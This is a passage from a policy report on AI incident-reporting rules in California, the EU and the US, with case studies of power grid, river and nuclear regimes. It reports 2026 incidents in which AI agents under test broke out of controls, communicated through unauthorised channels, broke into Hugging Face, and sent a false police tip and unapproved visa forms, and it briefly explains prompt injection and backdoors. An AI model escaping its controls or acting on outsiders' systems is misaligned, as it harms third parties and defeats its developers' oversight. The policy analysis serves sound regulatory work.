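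The deception clause is the only one left that might apply. The models communicated through unauthorised channels and got past the controls meant to isolate them, which resembles the behaviour the clause describes. The exception for evaluations might not apply, because OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, not whether they would deceive their developer. But breaking through a control is different from deceiving the people who run it, and the state would also have had to conclude that the episode demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Someone could plausibly argue that a model able to break into another company unprompted demonstrates such a risk, but a company's lawyers could just as plausibly reject that argument. Companies won't file many reports if their duty to do so depends on someone winning such an argument.

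State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, called the choice of the narrower law a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. On this point the record supports him. SB 1047's wording on autonomous behaviour and failed controls describes the Hugging Face intrusion fairly well, although the state would still have had to show an increased risk of critical harm. (The vetoed bill contained much else besides its definition of an incident, so this isn't a verdict on the veto.)

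### Why the EU's answer depends on luck

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, but whether it had to is less certain. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in Lawfare's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026) takes the contrary view in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*.

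Under the Act, whether an escape must be reported depends on what the model damages. Suppose two agents escape from identical tests in the same way. One finds a company's servers and compromises them, while the other finds nothing of interest and stops. The developer's controls failed equally in both cases, but only the first escape could be reportable, because only the first agent might have caused serious harm to property or exposed personal data.

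The Act also exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The Hugging Face intrusion involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the internal research model, according to Axios. OpenAI never intended to release the research model. If a prototype like that one acted alone, its developer could argue that the incident belonged to exempt research, however much damage it did. That argument would be much weaker for a model already on sale in Europe.

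OpenAI's decision to file a report does not settle the legal question. Commission officials described the companies' first briefings as voluntary and said they would consider whether to follow up more formally. Filing is also fairly easy and low-risk for a company in doubt, because the Commission has published a template and made clear that submitting a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Companies that want good relations with their regulator will often report when unsure, but those that care less about this can decide under the same definition not to report.

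### Failures during training and internal use

The Hugging Face intrusion, the false tip and the visa applications all happened while a company was testing its models, before any customer was involved. A law that covers only products on sale would miss the kind of incident that caused the most concern in 2026. GovAI recommends that reporting duties explicitly cover training, evaluation and internal use.

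Requiring developers to report every dangerous behaviour they provoke on purpose might lead them to run fewer tests, because their most successful tests would be the ones they had to report. California's exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception is sensible for this reason. When a model lies to a tester in a simulation, the developer gets useful information. But the reason for the exception no longer applies when the behaviour affects people who never agreed to take part in the test, such as when a model breaks into a real company.

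The US agencies' October guidance has the opposite emphasis. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, and secondarily for businesses that only use them. TechRadar objects that the organisations affected by the 2026 incidents were not training or evaluating agents. Under the guidance, developers should still notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including parties that were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. The guidance is voluntary, so affected organisations have no right to be notified or to receive these records.

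### Several agents and many small harms

Some failures arise from interactions between several systems. In Germany, fuel retailers' pricing algorithms began reacting to one another, and prices rose without any agreement between the companies. During the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems responding to each other helped cut nearly a trillion dollars from the value of shares within minutes. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, use both cases to criticise the Commission's draft guidelines on reporting incidents with high-risk AI systems. They argue that the draft assumes one system, one failure and a simple chain of cause and effect.

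Neither example involved a frontier model, and share prices recovered most of their losses the same day. The drafting problem is still real, because the EU's definition refers to "an AI system" and California's to "a frontier model", whereas the OECD and the US agencies both wrote "one or more". Those words would be easy to change, but deciding who has to report would be harder, because each company may see only its own agent behaving normally. A bank whose trading agent sold shares in a falling market would have no reason to think it had taken part in an incident. GovAI calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions back to its operator, which would help an investigator, but the bank still wouldn't know in advance that it had something to report. A regulator that can see the whole market is more likely than any participant to notice such harms.

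Repeated small harms go unreported for a different reason, which is that each one is minor by itself. One incomplete visa form is a nuisance to the official who deletes it, but thousands could slow down a consulate, and a steady trickle of false tips could waste a lot of detectives' time. California's thresholds for catastrophic risk apply to a single incident, so small events can't meet them by adding up. The OECD's definition includes a "series of events", which at least allows small events to be counted together. A developer using that definition would need to count minor events and either report once the total passed some level or send the authority regular totals.

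### Actions that an attacker prompted

The US agencies exclude some events because of their cause. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so they do not count them as a control incident. They treat actions caused by a deliberately planted backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, the same way.

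The distinction is justified because an agent that goes beyond its task unprompted has a different fault from one that falls for a trick, and the developer will need different remedies. Eurasia Review similarly notes that the two may call for different investigations even when the visible results look alike. An authority that counted both together would struggle to tell how often agents exceed their instructions.

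The distinction works badly as a condition for reporting, though. The victim of a break-in suffers the same loss either way, and the developer often won't know the cause at first. Hugging Face knew it had an intruder several days before the public learned that the intruder was a set of AI models. If a company has to establish the cause before it knows whether to report, its first report will be late. The EU and OECD definitions avoid this problem because they depend on the harm rather than on who prompted the action. Ordinary cybersecurity rules may also require companies to report an attack, and the October guidance reminds them to meet those obligations. It would make more sense for companies to report the event first and add the cause once investigators find it.

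### How low should the threshold be?

The main argument for a wider trigger is that, as GovAI observes, the public learned of the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the companies that suffered break-ins and the developers' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. GovAI therefore wants mandatory reporting to include near misses. Such a rule would be meant to catch warning signs like those OpenAI saw weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. A regulator might not have understood the signs or acted in time, but it would have had the chance, and so would other developers if the regulator had passed the warning on.

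But an authority can receive so many trivial reports that it overlooks the serious ones. That risk depends almost entirely on the threshold for reporting. Anthropic found three break-ins among its 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000, so a duty to report break-ins would put almost no burden on companies or the authority. In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, agents took unauthorised actions in about one run in 12. At that rate, 141,000 runs would produce more than 11,000 reports from one company. Normal testing, with safeguards on, should produce far fewer, but the number could still grow quickly if every unauthorised action had to be reported.

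The US agencies' definition of a near miss does not make clear which events count. An agent might try to reach a blocked website and fail. A second might get onto the open internet and do nothing there, and a third might enter a stranger's server and leave without touching anything. The third case would almost certainly be a control incident, and the second probably would be too if the operator meant to keep the agent offline. The first is harder to classify. As agents become more capable, it becomes more foreseeable that one will eventually get through, so almost any blocked attempt could present a "reasonably foreseeable" risk. But a successful block is also evidence that the controls are working.

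A more workable trigger would be an agent entering or acting on an outsider's system without authorisation, because people can observe that without predicting what might have followed. This test would cover the Hugging Face intrusion and the Australian breach, as well as the false tip and the visa forms if the law treated an unapproved submission as unauthorised. The number of reports would be manageable at present. Even the Mitiga executive's higher estimate of 80 events in four months comes to about one per working day for four companies combined, and only about half of the disclosed events reached an outsider.

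On its own, this test would miss serious failures inside the developer. If OpenAI's models had compromised only OpenAI's research infrastructure, nobody outside the company would have been entitled to know, although the lesson for other developers would have been much the same. A second trigger could cover agents that defeat the developer's own security controls or monitoring. Developers could report blocked attempts as a periodic count, which would let an authority see whether they were becoming more common without opening a file on each one.

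Individual reports could be short. Eurasia Review proposes a standard record of the agent's task, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained it and the effects that followed. An engineer who already has the transcript could probably fill that in within an hour or two. Working out why the agent crossed the boundary could take weeks, so it would be reasonable to require that only for the more serious cases.

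A wide duty also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents if it covers only those they discover. Anthropic found the false tip because it chose to search its old transcripts, and it then drew criticism from the Philadelphia police and bad headlines. A rival that never searched would have had nothing to disclose. Legal protection for companies that report candidly would weaken this incentive, but a law would probably also need to require developers to scan their test records and keep them long enough for someone else to check. GovAI recommends that lawmakers specify which data developers must preserve.

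An employee reading a transcript will usually be the first person to apply whatever reporting threshold a legislature chooses. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar asked for the company's internal protocols for when staff must escalate an incident to leadership and when the company must tell the government and those affected. If those protocols define an incident more narrowly than the law does, reportable events may never reach anyone with the authority to report them.

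## How did voluntary cooperation over shared resources become binding?

Electricity companies, port authorities and countries that share a river started with voluntary arrangements much like those AI developers have now. Binding rules usually came after a disaster, but they came quickly only where somebody had already drafted them or where they required little of governments.

### The North American power grid

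Neighbouring power companies link their lines to share electricity, so one company's mistake can black out another's customers. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), written by two lawyers at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), traces the industry's joint operating guides to an informal committee of 1962. After a blackout across the north-eastern United States in 1965, the companies formed a national council to develop common reliability criteria. The council, which later became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), could not punish anyone and relied on peer pressure and each company's interest in a stable grid.

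In the 1990s the industry became more competitive, and a company that spent money protecting its neighbours' supply might now be helping its rivals. The council's expert panel and a federal task force both concluded that the rules had to become mandatory. The council then reorganised itself within about a year, copying the system in which American stock exchanges police their own members under a federal agency's supervision. By February 1999 it had an agreed draft law, supported by power companies, large customers and the Canadian industry. Members of Congress put the text into several bills, but none passed. The hardest arguments were over the role of regional bodies and the balance between state and federal power.

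On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada, and cost about $10 billion. A joint American and Canadian task force found that several organisations had caused it by violating NERC's voluntary standards, according to FERC's *Statement* (2007). The blackout created enough support in Congress to pass a law making such standards binding. Congress passed it in August 2005, in almost the same words the industry had agreed on six years earlier.

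Under the law, NERC writes and enforces the standards, while FERC approves them and can order changes. NERC must be independent of the companies but give them fair representation. Electricity users ultimately fund NERC. FMLink's *FERC approves 83 NERC reliability standards* (2007) reports that FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards before it in March 2007. Those 83 became enforceable that June, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

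When NERC first filed 102 standards for approval in April 2006, companies had already been using 90 of them voluntarily for a year, so they had time to practise before anyone could fine them. The law left out local distribution lines and could not bind Canada. Québec passed its own law in 2006, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 11*.

Rick Sergel, then NERC's president, said in a statement carried by ElectricNet (2007) that voluntary guidelines had "worked very well to a point, but they were not enough". It is hard to tell whether binding standards have made the grid more reliable, because blackouts on the scale of 2003 are too rare for a simple comparison of their frequency before and after. First and Faugust judge the system a success, though they work for the regulator that supervises it. They write that enforcement began with rigid rules and heavy paperwork for every violation,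 and later concentrated on the violations that posed the most risk.

### The Rhine before and after the Sandoz fire

On the Rhine, binding treaties came first and achieved little. The countries along the river founded the International Commission for the Protection of the Rhine (ICPR) in 1950, and in 1976 they agreed one treaty on chemical pollution and another on salt. *From Sandoz to Salmon* (Villamayor-Tomas, Fleischman and colleagues, 2014) explains why progress was slow. Under the chemicals treaty, governments had to work out which substances to regulate, and they picked 83 out of 15,000 for further investigation. A proposed emission standard for cadmium did not appear until 1983. The French parliament did not approve the salt treaty until 1983 either, and while it delayed, Dutch market gardeners sued the French potassium mines that were discharging the salt. The Netherlands bore most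 of the cost of the pollution, while most of the polluting industry was upstream in France and Germany.

On 1 November 1986, a warehouse owned by the chemical company Sandoz burned down near Basel, Switzerland. Water from the fire hoses washed about 30 tonnes of pesticides into the Rhine. Fish died along more than 400 km of the river, and waterworks stopped drawing from it, according to ICPR's *The Rhine* (2016).

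The Rhine countries already had an international alarm system. But the Swiss authorities told their neighbours the day after the fire that there was no cause for concern, and issued a warning only on the evening of the second day, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Europeans lambaste Swiss handling of Rhine spill*. The alarm centre in Basel had also changed its telex number two days before the fire without telling anyone. Switzerland acknowledged a delay of up to 24 hours, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. Germany's environment agency (UBA) later wrote in *Sandoz chemical spill 25 years on* (2011) that Switzerland and West Germany had exchanged no information at all. The reports from 1986 suggest that Switzerland did send a warning, but late. In either case, West Germany had to raise the alarm itself.

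Chemists testing the river then found a poison that had not been at the Sandoz plant. It came from the neighbouring Ciba-Geigy plant, which had accidentally released about 90 gallons of pesticide two days before the fire and kept quiet about it.

Ministers from the Rhine countries met within two weeks, and 11 months after the fire they adopted the Rhine Action Programme. The programme was a political commitment, not a treaty. It set numerical targets, such as halving discharges of about 40 substances between 1985 and 1995, but largely left each country to choose how to meet them. The work cost an estimated €13 billion between 1989 and 1995, of which €9 billion went on better sewage treatment.

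From 1985 to 2000, discharges of most priority pollutants from identifiable sources such as factories and sewage works fell by 70% to 100%, according to ICPR's *Rhine Action Programme (1987)*. UBA reports that accidental pollution has fallen by more than 99% since the Sandoz spill, but that was one of Europe's worst chemical spills, so almost any later period would look good by comparison. European pollution law developed alongside the programme, so these improvements can't all be attributed to the programme. Pollution without a single source, such as run-off from farms, proved harder to control.

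The programme was voluntary, but a company that ignored it could reasonably expect to be taken to court. Villamayor-Tomas and colleagues attribute much of the programme's success to continuing Dutch threats to claim compensation from upstream polluters, and to Dutch money that helped those polluters clean up. The chemical industry also had a badly damaged reputation to repair. The programme's success therefore does not show that soft commitments work better than treaties.

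Governments concluded a new treaty, the *Convention on the Protection of the Rhine*, in April 1999, and it took effect in January 2003 (Dutch Treaty Database, 1999). It kept the limit values and other decisions made under the 1976 chemicals treaty (Institute for European Environmental Policy, 2022). It also obliges governments to warn each other immediately of accidents that threaten the river, but the commission's cleanup proposals remain recommendations. Most of the river's improvement happened before the treaty took effect.

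### How a river warning travels

The Danube countries built their warning system before their treaty took effect. The system began work in April 1997, and the treaty that requires it came into force 18 months later. It now links 14 alert centres in 13 countries. ICPDR's *International Operations Manual for PIACs of the Danube AEWS* (2019), from the commission that runs the system, sets out what happens after a spill:

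1. A national authority reports the spill to its country's alert centre, where experts assess whether the pollution could cross a border.
2. The centre compares the amount spilled with a threshold, which depends on how hazardous the substance is and how large the river is. For the mildest hazardous class, the threshold is 10,000 kg or litres in a river flowing at less than 1,000 cubic metres a second and ten times as much in a larger one, according to *Alert thresholds for water pollution incidents*.
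3. The centre files a warning on a shared website. To save time it need only fill in the priority fields, and the website selects the downstream countries that should receive it.
4. Each recipient confirms that it has the message. If no confirmation arrives within three hours, the sender must send the warning again.
5. The sender adds details as it learns them. Once the pollution has left the country, the next centre downstream takes over and decides whether to warn countries beyond it.
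6. After a major incident, the centres write a summary that includes a critical evaluation of how the procedure worked.

A centre that finds pollution without knowing its source sends a request for information upstream. The manual advises it to consider warning downstream countries at the same time.

Centres should send an alert whenever an accident might harm another country, even if the amount is below the threshold, partly to avoid "any suspicions of hiding facts". An AI incident law could likewise set a fixed trigger for compulsory reports and explicitly invite reports of incidents below it.

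The secretariat tests the whole network every six months. Such a test would probably have missed the change to Basel's telex number, which happened only two days before the warehouse fire. But under the three-hour rule, a centre writing to the old number would have noticed the same day that nobody had replied.

The Rhine warning system works in much the same way. Under ICPR's *International Warning- and Alarm Plan Rhine* (2009), a centre can leave the name of the pollutant blank to avoid delaying the first report. When it cannot locate the source, it sends a "search report" upstream and downstream. Monitoring stations have guidance values for dozens of substances, such as a daily average of 1 microgram of mercury per litre, but experts can issue a report even when readings are below them. A later version of the plan from IKSR (the commission's German initials) also requires an information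 notice for harmless events that may alarm the public or the media, so that the other centres get a reliable account.

In 2025 the Rhine centres dealt with 20 events, according to IKSR's *Internationaler Warn- und Alarmplan Rhein (IWAP)* (2026). Two led to full warnings and the rest to information notices. The number of reports with a probable industrial source has ranged from 32 in 1989 to two in 2002 and 2007, and was three in 2025. IKSR cautions against treating these numbers as a record of how clean the river is, because better instruments now detect substances that nobody could measure before. Counts of AI incidents will have the same problem, since reports may rise after a new law simply because developers are looking harder.

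The Danube centres registered 61 accidents between 1997 and 2006, 35 of them involving oil, according to Danube Watch's *Danger heading downstream* (2006). The system's biggest early test came in 2000, when spills at the Romanian mining towns of Baia Mare and Baia Borsa polluted the Tisza, a tributary of the Danube. ICPDR's *AEWS* credits the warnings with preventing more extensive damage downstream. The commission is judging its own system, but the claim is plausible because a waterworks can only close its intake in time if it knows pollution is coming.

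### European air pollution

In the early 1970s, Scandinavian governments suspected that sulphur from chimneys in Britain and continental Europe was acidifying their lakes. The countries they blamed could reasonably ask for proof, which required measurements that all sides accepted. The OECD began a joint measurement programme in 1972, and a permanent European monitoring network followed in 1977.

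The members of the first treaty, the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, agreed to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and to share information about it, but the treaty set no emission limits. A 1984 protocol gave the monitoring network regular funding from its members. The 1985 sulphur protocol, which took effect in 1987, set the first binding cut and required its members to reduce their sulphur emissions by at least 30% from the 1980 level by 1993.

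Alarm about dying forests turned West Germany from an opponent of emission limits into a supporter, but no single disaster prompted the move to binding limits. Britain, Poland and the United States stayed out of the 1985 protocol. The countries that joined later cut their combined sulphur emissions by more than half. This figure overstates the protocol's effect, because countries that expected a 30% cut to be easy were the most likely to join. A second sulphur protocol, in 1994, replaced the flat 30% cut with a separate target for each country that took account of how much acid the affected soils and lakes could absorb. It also set up a committee to review compliance but did not introduce fines.

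Fifteen years passed between the first joint measurements and the first binding limit. The 1994 targets would have been impossible without the monitoring data on whose sulphur landed where.

### Port inspections

Safety rules for ships were already binding by the 1970s, but enforcement was poor. The country whose flag a ship flies is responsible for its condition, but some ships rarely visit that country. In March 1978 several western European maritime authorities agreed to check working conditions on foreign ships in their ports. The same month the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany, and the resulting outcry pushed governments towards a broader agreement.

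Fourteen maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum in January 1982. It is an administrative agreement, not a treaty, and it creates no safety standards. Inspectors check ships against existing conventions from international maritime and labour bodies, and can detain a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it. Each authority originally agreed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports. The authorities share their results, so a ship that passes in Rotterdam need not repeat the inspection in Le Havre a week later. Ships from countries that have not ratified a convention get no easier treatment.

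Shipowners had binding duties throughout, but the inspectors' promise to check on them was voluntary. An EU directive of 1995 made inspection a legal duty for member states from July 1996. Canada, which also takes part, still inspects ships under the voluntary memorandum. The effect on safety is difficult to measure from the number of detentions, because inspectors choose ships they expect to fail.

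The memorandum's example suggests that a group of AI regulators could start checking models against someone else's published standard without first negotiating a treaty. They would still need the power to act on what they found. National law had already given the port authorities the power to detain ships.

### Nuclear accidents

The International Atomic Energy Agency issued voluntary guidelines in 1985 on reporting nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout.

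Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it came into force a month later. A country must notify others "forthwith" of an accident that may send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border. It must give the time, location and nature of the accident, then supply further information that helps others limit the harm.

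The convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to report. The country where the accident happens decides for itself whether a release could be significant for other countries. The duty to report does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though the nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily. The convention does nothing directly to make reactors safer, a task that stayed with national regulators and, later, operators' own peer reviews. Very few accidents have been serious enough to test it, so its effect is largely unknown.

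### Why some rules came faster than others

The next table compares how long it took to get from the main prompting event to a binding rule.

| Case | First joint arrangement | Main prompting event | Binding rule takes effect | Time from event to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear notification | 1985 guidelines | Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention, October 1986 | 6 months |
| Power grid | 1962 operating committee | Blackout, August 2003 | Enforceable standards, June 2007 | Just under 4 years |
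| Air pollution | 1972 measurement programme | Forest damage, early 1980s | Sulphur protocol, 1987 | About 5 years |
| Rhine | 1950 commission | Sandoz fire, November 1986 | New convention, January 2003 (after the voluntary programme of 1987) | 16 years |
| Port inspections | March 1978 agreement | *Amoco Cadiz*, March 1978 | EU directive, July 1996 | 18 years |
| Danube warnings | 1997 warning system | No single event | Convention, October 1998 | Not applicable |

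Having a text ready clearly helped, but it wasn't enough on its own. The nuclear negotiators could build on guidelines from the year before, and Congress had the industry's draft for the grid. But that draft had been ready for four years before the blackout without becoming law.

The burden of the duty probably matters just as much. The nuclear convention requires a government to pass on information, whereas the sulphur protocol could require expensive changes at power stations. If AI follows the same pattern, a duty to report incidents should be much easier to agree on than a power to stop a release. The quickest agreements may also be the weakest, as the nuclear convention's lack of a deadline or penalties suggests.

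These cases are a biased sample because all of them produced lasting results. The Nile and many fisheries have also had joint institutions and plenty of warning, but cooperation there has produced much less.

### Ostrom's principles

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied irrigation systems, fisheries and forests that their users had managed successfully for generations. These are common-pool resources, meaning that it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is no longer there for the others. Ostrom showed that users often prevented overuse themselves, although many economists had assumed that only private ownership or state control could do so. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2010) reviews research on the many arrangements users have made. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sets out Ostrom's eight principles for lasting institutions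 and applies them to AI. The right-hand column below compares these principles with the cases in this section.

| Principle | How the cases compare |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Mostly borne out. A river basin and a linked grid have physical limits, but air pollution needed years of measurement to show who was involved |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with contributions in proportion to benefits | Borne out by the 1994 sulphur targets and by Dutch payments to upstream polluters |
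| A say in the rules for those they affect | Mixed. Power companies help to write grid standards, but people living along the Rhine had little direct say |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Half borne out. Every lasting regime monitors something, but the monitors mostly answer to governments |
| Penalties that increase with the seriousness of the offence | Borne out by the grid and the ports. The river warning systems and the nuclear convention rely on reputation |
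| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Not borne out on the Rhine, where lawsuits over salt lasted for decades but still put pressure on polluters |
| Official recognition of the users' right to organise | Important for the grid, where NERC needed a statute. Hardly relevant where the members are governments |
| Several layers of organisation, each handling what suits its scale | Borne out by the Danube's national centres and the grid's regional bodies |

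*Governing large-scale social-ecological systems* (Fleischman, Ban and colleagues, 2014) tested the principles on the Rhine, the ozone layer, Atlantic bluefin tuna, Indonesian forests and the Great Barrier Reef. It found support for boundaries, monitoring, sanctions, fit with local conditions and conflict resolution, but no support for the right to organise or for making monitors accountable to users. Scientists and campaign groups seemed to matter more in these large systems than in the small communities Ostrom studied. The paper treats its five cases as a source of hypotheses rather than a strong test of the theory.

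Villamayor-Tomas and colleagues reached similar conclusions about the Rhine, where having a say in decisions also explained little. They added outside shocks, such as the Sandoz fire, and the role of interest groups, which the theory had not emphasised. The findings on monitoring and sanctions are probably the most useful for AI policy, because developers' voluntary frameworks are weakest on both.

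### Where the comparison with shared resources fails

Once one boat catches a fish, no other boat can catch it, but any number of regulators can read the same incident report. AI incident reporting therefore doesn't need quotas or other rules to prevent overuse.

The difficulty is getting people to contribute. A developer that reports a failure pays for the investigation and risks embarrassment or a lawsuit, while most of the benefit goes to others. Economists call this a provision problem, and Villamayor-Tomas and colleagues think river pollution partly resembles one. They point out that a chemical company does not usually depend on clean water as a fisherman does. It can pollute the river for years without harming its own business.

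AI developers are often in the chemical company's position. The false tip to the Philadelphia police could have wasted detectives' time, but it did not disrupt Anthropic's own service. A power company may lose its own supply when it neglects the shared grid. Power companies therefore had a stronger reason to cooperate than AI developers do, and their voluntary system still proved inadequate after 35 years. This is a fairly strong argument against relying on peer pressure among AI companies.

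Some information also loses its value once other people have it. A full account of an AI failure might reveal a training method or an unpatched security flaw, whereas news of a chemical spill can damage a company's reputation but doesn't teach a competitor how to make a better pesticide. The river systems partly solve this problem because their first message covers only what happened, where and when. The two-stage AI reports that Wei and Heim suggest would likewise let a developer keep sensitive technical detail for a later report with fewer readers.

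Copying information is free, but Garrido-Merchán notes that sharing it takes money and staff time because someone has to store, check and document the data. An alert centre's experts can also assess only so many messages in a day.

Perhaps the most important difference is that outsiders can detect pollution in a river. Ciba-Geigy kept its spill secret, but chemists testing the water could still detect the pesticide. A failure inside an AI company may leave traces only in the company's own records, which strengthens the case for requiring developers to preserve them.

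### Four sticking points

Investigators often struggle to work out who caused an incident. In June 2025 German monitors found high levels of naphthalene, a toxic component of coal tar and fuel, in the Rhine near the Dutch border. They upgraded their notice to a warning the next day and asked nearby industrial sites about their discharges. IKSR reports that the pollution had passed by 20 June and that the search did not find who caused it. But the authorities had already told the water suppliers, who could protect their customers without knowing who was responsible. AI incident systems should likewise send warnings before anyone knows whose agent was responsible. After the Hugging Face intrusion, that took several days to emerge.

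The second obstacle is cost. The Netherlands paid some upstream polluters to clean up, which seems unfair but got results sooner than waiting for them to volunteer. Neighbouring governments on the Rhine also share the cost of two monitoring stations. Switzerland and the German state of Baden-Württemberg have run one together since 1994, and the Netherlands and North Rhine-Westphalia have run the other since 2001. Joint stations save money and make it harder for either side to dispute the readings. The EU contributes too, and in May 2026 the commission secured a grant for a new computer model to track spills downstream, according to ICPR (2026). Small countries could likewise share an AI testing laboratory, especially if none could afford a good one alone.

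Governments also protect their sovereignty. The Danube manual leaves each country in full control of its national warning system and standardises only the messages between countries. Québec accepted mandatory grid standards through its own legislation, not by submitting to an American regulator. In all these cases, governments were more willing to tell their neighbours about a problem than to let them decide what to do about it. A regional AI agreement would probably have to start with a common report form and leave investigation and penalties to its members.

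The last problem arises when the same body collects information and punishes people for what it learns. The stated aims of the Rhine and Danube systems are to warn people and to help find the polluter. This causes little trouble between the alert centres, because the official who sends the warning usually did not cause the spill. But a company that reports its own spill may be fined and billed for the damage. AI developers would be in a similar position under a law that relied on them to report their own failures, unless the reports went to a body that could not punish them, as many voluntary aviation reports in the US do.

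## How does the European Union combine a voluntary code with binding duties?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, but sets no deadline in days. The deadlines are in a voluntary code of practice. A company that doesn't sign the code must still report, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine it if it doesn't.

### Two reporting tracks

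The Act has one reporting duty for models and another for products. The duty for models, in Article 55, applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The threshold is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations of training compute, according to a Commission statement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Open-source models above this threshold are not exempt, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

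Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, which are AI products for uses the Act treats as sensitive. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, gives the example of software that screens job applicants. If a recruitment company built such software on an OpenAI model and it caused a serious incident, the company would report under Article 73. OpenAI might also have to report under Article 55 if its model had contributed to the incident.

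Both tracks use the same definition of a serious incident but differ on most other points. The terms below for high-risk systems come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, and the fines come from Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) and ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026).

| | Article 55: models with systemic risk | Article 73: high-risk systems |
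|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The company that provides the model | The company that provides the system |
| Trigger | A serious incident | A serious incident with an established or reasonably likely causal link to the system |
| Recipient | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened |
| Deadline in the Act | "Without undue delay" | Immediately, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law |
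| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million for breaches of the high-risk rules, by ABC Color's account |
| Start date | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 in practice, after a postponement |

Under Article 73, the company itself has to investigate the incident, assess the risk and correct the fault. It may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has told the authorities. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and must notify the Commission of the incident immediately, whether or not it has acted. If the same hiring software failed in Spain and Poland, each country's authority would get its own report, and only the Commission would be certain to hear about both.

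### What the code adds to the law

The code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay", a phrase that could reasonably mean two days for a power cut and a month for a subtler kind of harm. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, with nearly a thousand companies, campaign groups and other interested parties taking part. After its publication in July 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed it as an adequate way to comply with the Act. Of its chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, only the last covers incidents, and it is meant for developers of models with systemic risk.

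Article 55 imposes the duty to report whether or not a company signs the code, but signing gives the company an accepted way to prove that it has complied. Suppose a company sends its first report four days after it learns that its model was involved in a serious cyberattack. The code allows five days, so a signatory could cite that deadline if anyone accused it of undue delay. A company outside the code would have to persuade the AI Office that four days was quick enough. It would probably succeed, but it would also have to show separately that every other part of its safety work complies.

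This division of labour came partly from the Act's history. The Commission's original proposal of 2021 regulated AI by its use and had no adequate way to handle a model with thousands of uses. Negotiators added duties for general-purpose models before reaching a deal in December 2023, and they left the details to a code that would serve until technical standards were ready. Uuk, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, argues that using a code lets the rules adapt as the technology changes. Revising a code should be easier than getting 27 governments and a parliament to amend a law.

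### How a signatory reports an incident

Commitment 9 of the safety and security chapter sets out the procedure. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it has five parts:

1. Tracking. The company looks for incidents in places such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. It also tells users and businesses that build on its model how they can report one.
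2. First report. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:
   - 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
   - 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
   - 10 days for a death
   - 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.
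3. Updates. While the incident remains unresolved, the company sends further information at least every four weeks.
4. Final report. This is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution and must include an analysis of the root cause.
5. Records. The company keeps its documentation for at least five years.

The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. It also covers the company's response and anything the company thinks the authorities should do. The company can explain the cause in a later report. If a company took three months to resolve an incident, the AI Office might not receive the complete analysis until about five months after the incident began, although the updates due every four weeks should contain some of it.

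A company must report once it reasonably suspects that its model was responsible, which should discourage it from waiting for an internal investigation to finish. But a deadline that runs from discovery doesn't address poor monitoring, as in the Philadelphia case.

Companies may be able to avoid the five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not list these breaches separately, and the code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority in any conflict. A company could therefore argue that a break-in that caused none of the harms listed in the Act was not a serious incident, so the five-day limit never applied. This gap matters because AI agents carried out break-ins in 2026.

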